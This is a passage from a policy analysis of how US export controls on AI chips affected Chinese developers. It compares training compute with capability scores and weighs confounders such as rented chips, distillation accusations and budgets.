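A six-month delay in compute may delay ability by much less, because better methods also improve ability. If each year Chinese compute doubles and better methods triple its effectiveness, a company six months behind in compute is only about 2.3 months behind in ability, unless the shortage also slows its research.

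ChinaTalk says its model doesn't measure how capable AI systems are, and that the gap in ability between Chinese and American systems is probably smaller than the gap in compute because Chinese developers can follow and distil American models. But they still need many chips to run a good model for millions of users, and the rule's limit of about 760 H100s is low enough to affect that too.

### Strong models from little compute

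Chinese developers have built good models with much less compute than many American models used, and even supporters of the controls accept this. Asia Society acknowledges that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the training cost. Epoch AI's estimates in the table show how large the difference in compute can be. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch's capabilities index.

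| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
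| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Ordinary progress explains part of the difference. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model released six months later should need about 1.7 times less, which leaves a factor of nearly seven unexplained. Moonshot's engineers may have been unusually good, but they may also have learned from American models or tuned K2.5 to public benchmarks. The compute estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong, since Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

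DeepSeek-V3 looks less exceptional when the dates are taken into account. It used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4, but it came out 21 months later, when the same trend would predict about a seventh. (V3 also scored higher, so it still did somewhat better than the trend.)

American companies don't always need huge amounts of compute either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, and the model scored five points lower, a difference within the margin of error. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. The apparent Chinese advantage therefore depends heavily on which American model is in the comparison.

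#### What the engineers changed

Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. Z.ai makes a similar claim about GLM-5.4, which it released in late November 2026. It says a new design lets the model perform as well with 750 billion parameters as it otherwise would with two to three trillion.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system can rival one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems on some measures, according to an analyst in The Straits Times, but it costs $8 million and uses up scarce Chinese chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 succeeds, it will be much better evidence that Chinese companies can manage without Nvidia than any model they trained on Nvidia's H800s or rented Blackwells.

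Chinese models can also be cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, so DeepSeek's lower price may reflect a smaller profit or a subsidy as well as better engineering.

#### Whether scarcity helped

Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies have focused on efficiency in response to limited compute and tighter budgets. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's adaptations as increasingly durable. If scarcity led engineers to methods they would otherwise have missed, those methods would offset some of the lost chips.

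Chinese engineers did a lot with the few chips they had. But an efficient developer would usually build an even better model with more chips, so their success doesn't show that the missing chips would have been useless.

Scarcity may also have limited training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used only about 27% more compute than V3 had a year earlier, while the leading models' compute was growing fivefold a year. DeepSeek may instead have preferred to improve a model it already had. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released only nine months after DeepSeek-V3, used over four times as much compute, so not every Chinese developer was limited in this way.

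### What confuses the comparison

Four things make it hard to separate the effect of the controls from everything else.

**Leaked and rented chips.** Chinese developers apparently trained some of their best models on chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a White House official alleged that K3 was one of these models. If so, K3 doesn't show what developers can do without such chips.

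**Learning from American models.** Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, so they have a commercial interest in the accusation. If the accusation is true, distillation has narrowed the gap more than Chinese developers could have with only their own compute and research.

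It also makes recent delays harder to interpret. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who said that blocking distillation has a quicker effect because it disrupts the later stages of training, which developers use to update existing models. Losing rented chips would have more effect on the first stage, which takes far more compute. By this reasoning, GLM-5.5's original delay is weak evidence about the effect of chip controls.

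**Chinese developers have less money**, and might have trained smaller models even with free access to Nvidia's chips. Alibaba's total capital spending was $7.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026, an eighth of what the American cloud giants together paid Nvidia in roughly the same period. The controls probably explain part of this difference, because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

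The Chinese government blocked imports of hundreds of thousands of H200s in 2026, so American controls were not the only cause of that year's shortage.

### What survives these problems

Under partial, leaky export controls, Chinese developers stayed within about 14 months of the American frontier, and usually much closer. The controls did not keep them several years behind, regardless of how they kept up.

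It is also fairly safe to say that developers ran short of compute in 2026, because the service limits, the high chip prices in China and engineers' accounts all point to a shortage. The effect on research is less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources and no one has measured how many months developers lost.

The average gap of seven months doesn't show how much the controls set Chinese developers back. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so there is no earlier gap to compare with. The controls could account for all seven months if Chinese models would otherwise have been level, or for none of the average gap if they would have been just as far behind anyway.

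A worldwide cut in compute would probably also have a larger effect than the controls had on Chinese developers. Chinese developers could copy ideas from American companies that had plenty of chips, and distil their models. If every developer were short of chips, none would have a well-supplied leader to learn from. But developers everywhere would also have more reason to save compute, which might reduce the difference.

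The November 2026 rule could provide a better test, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. According to Triolo, cited in Lin, Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two during 2027, lost compute will be a likely cause. The comparison would be most reliable if American companies blocked distillation by all four equally well.
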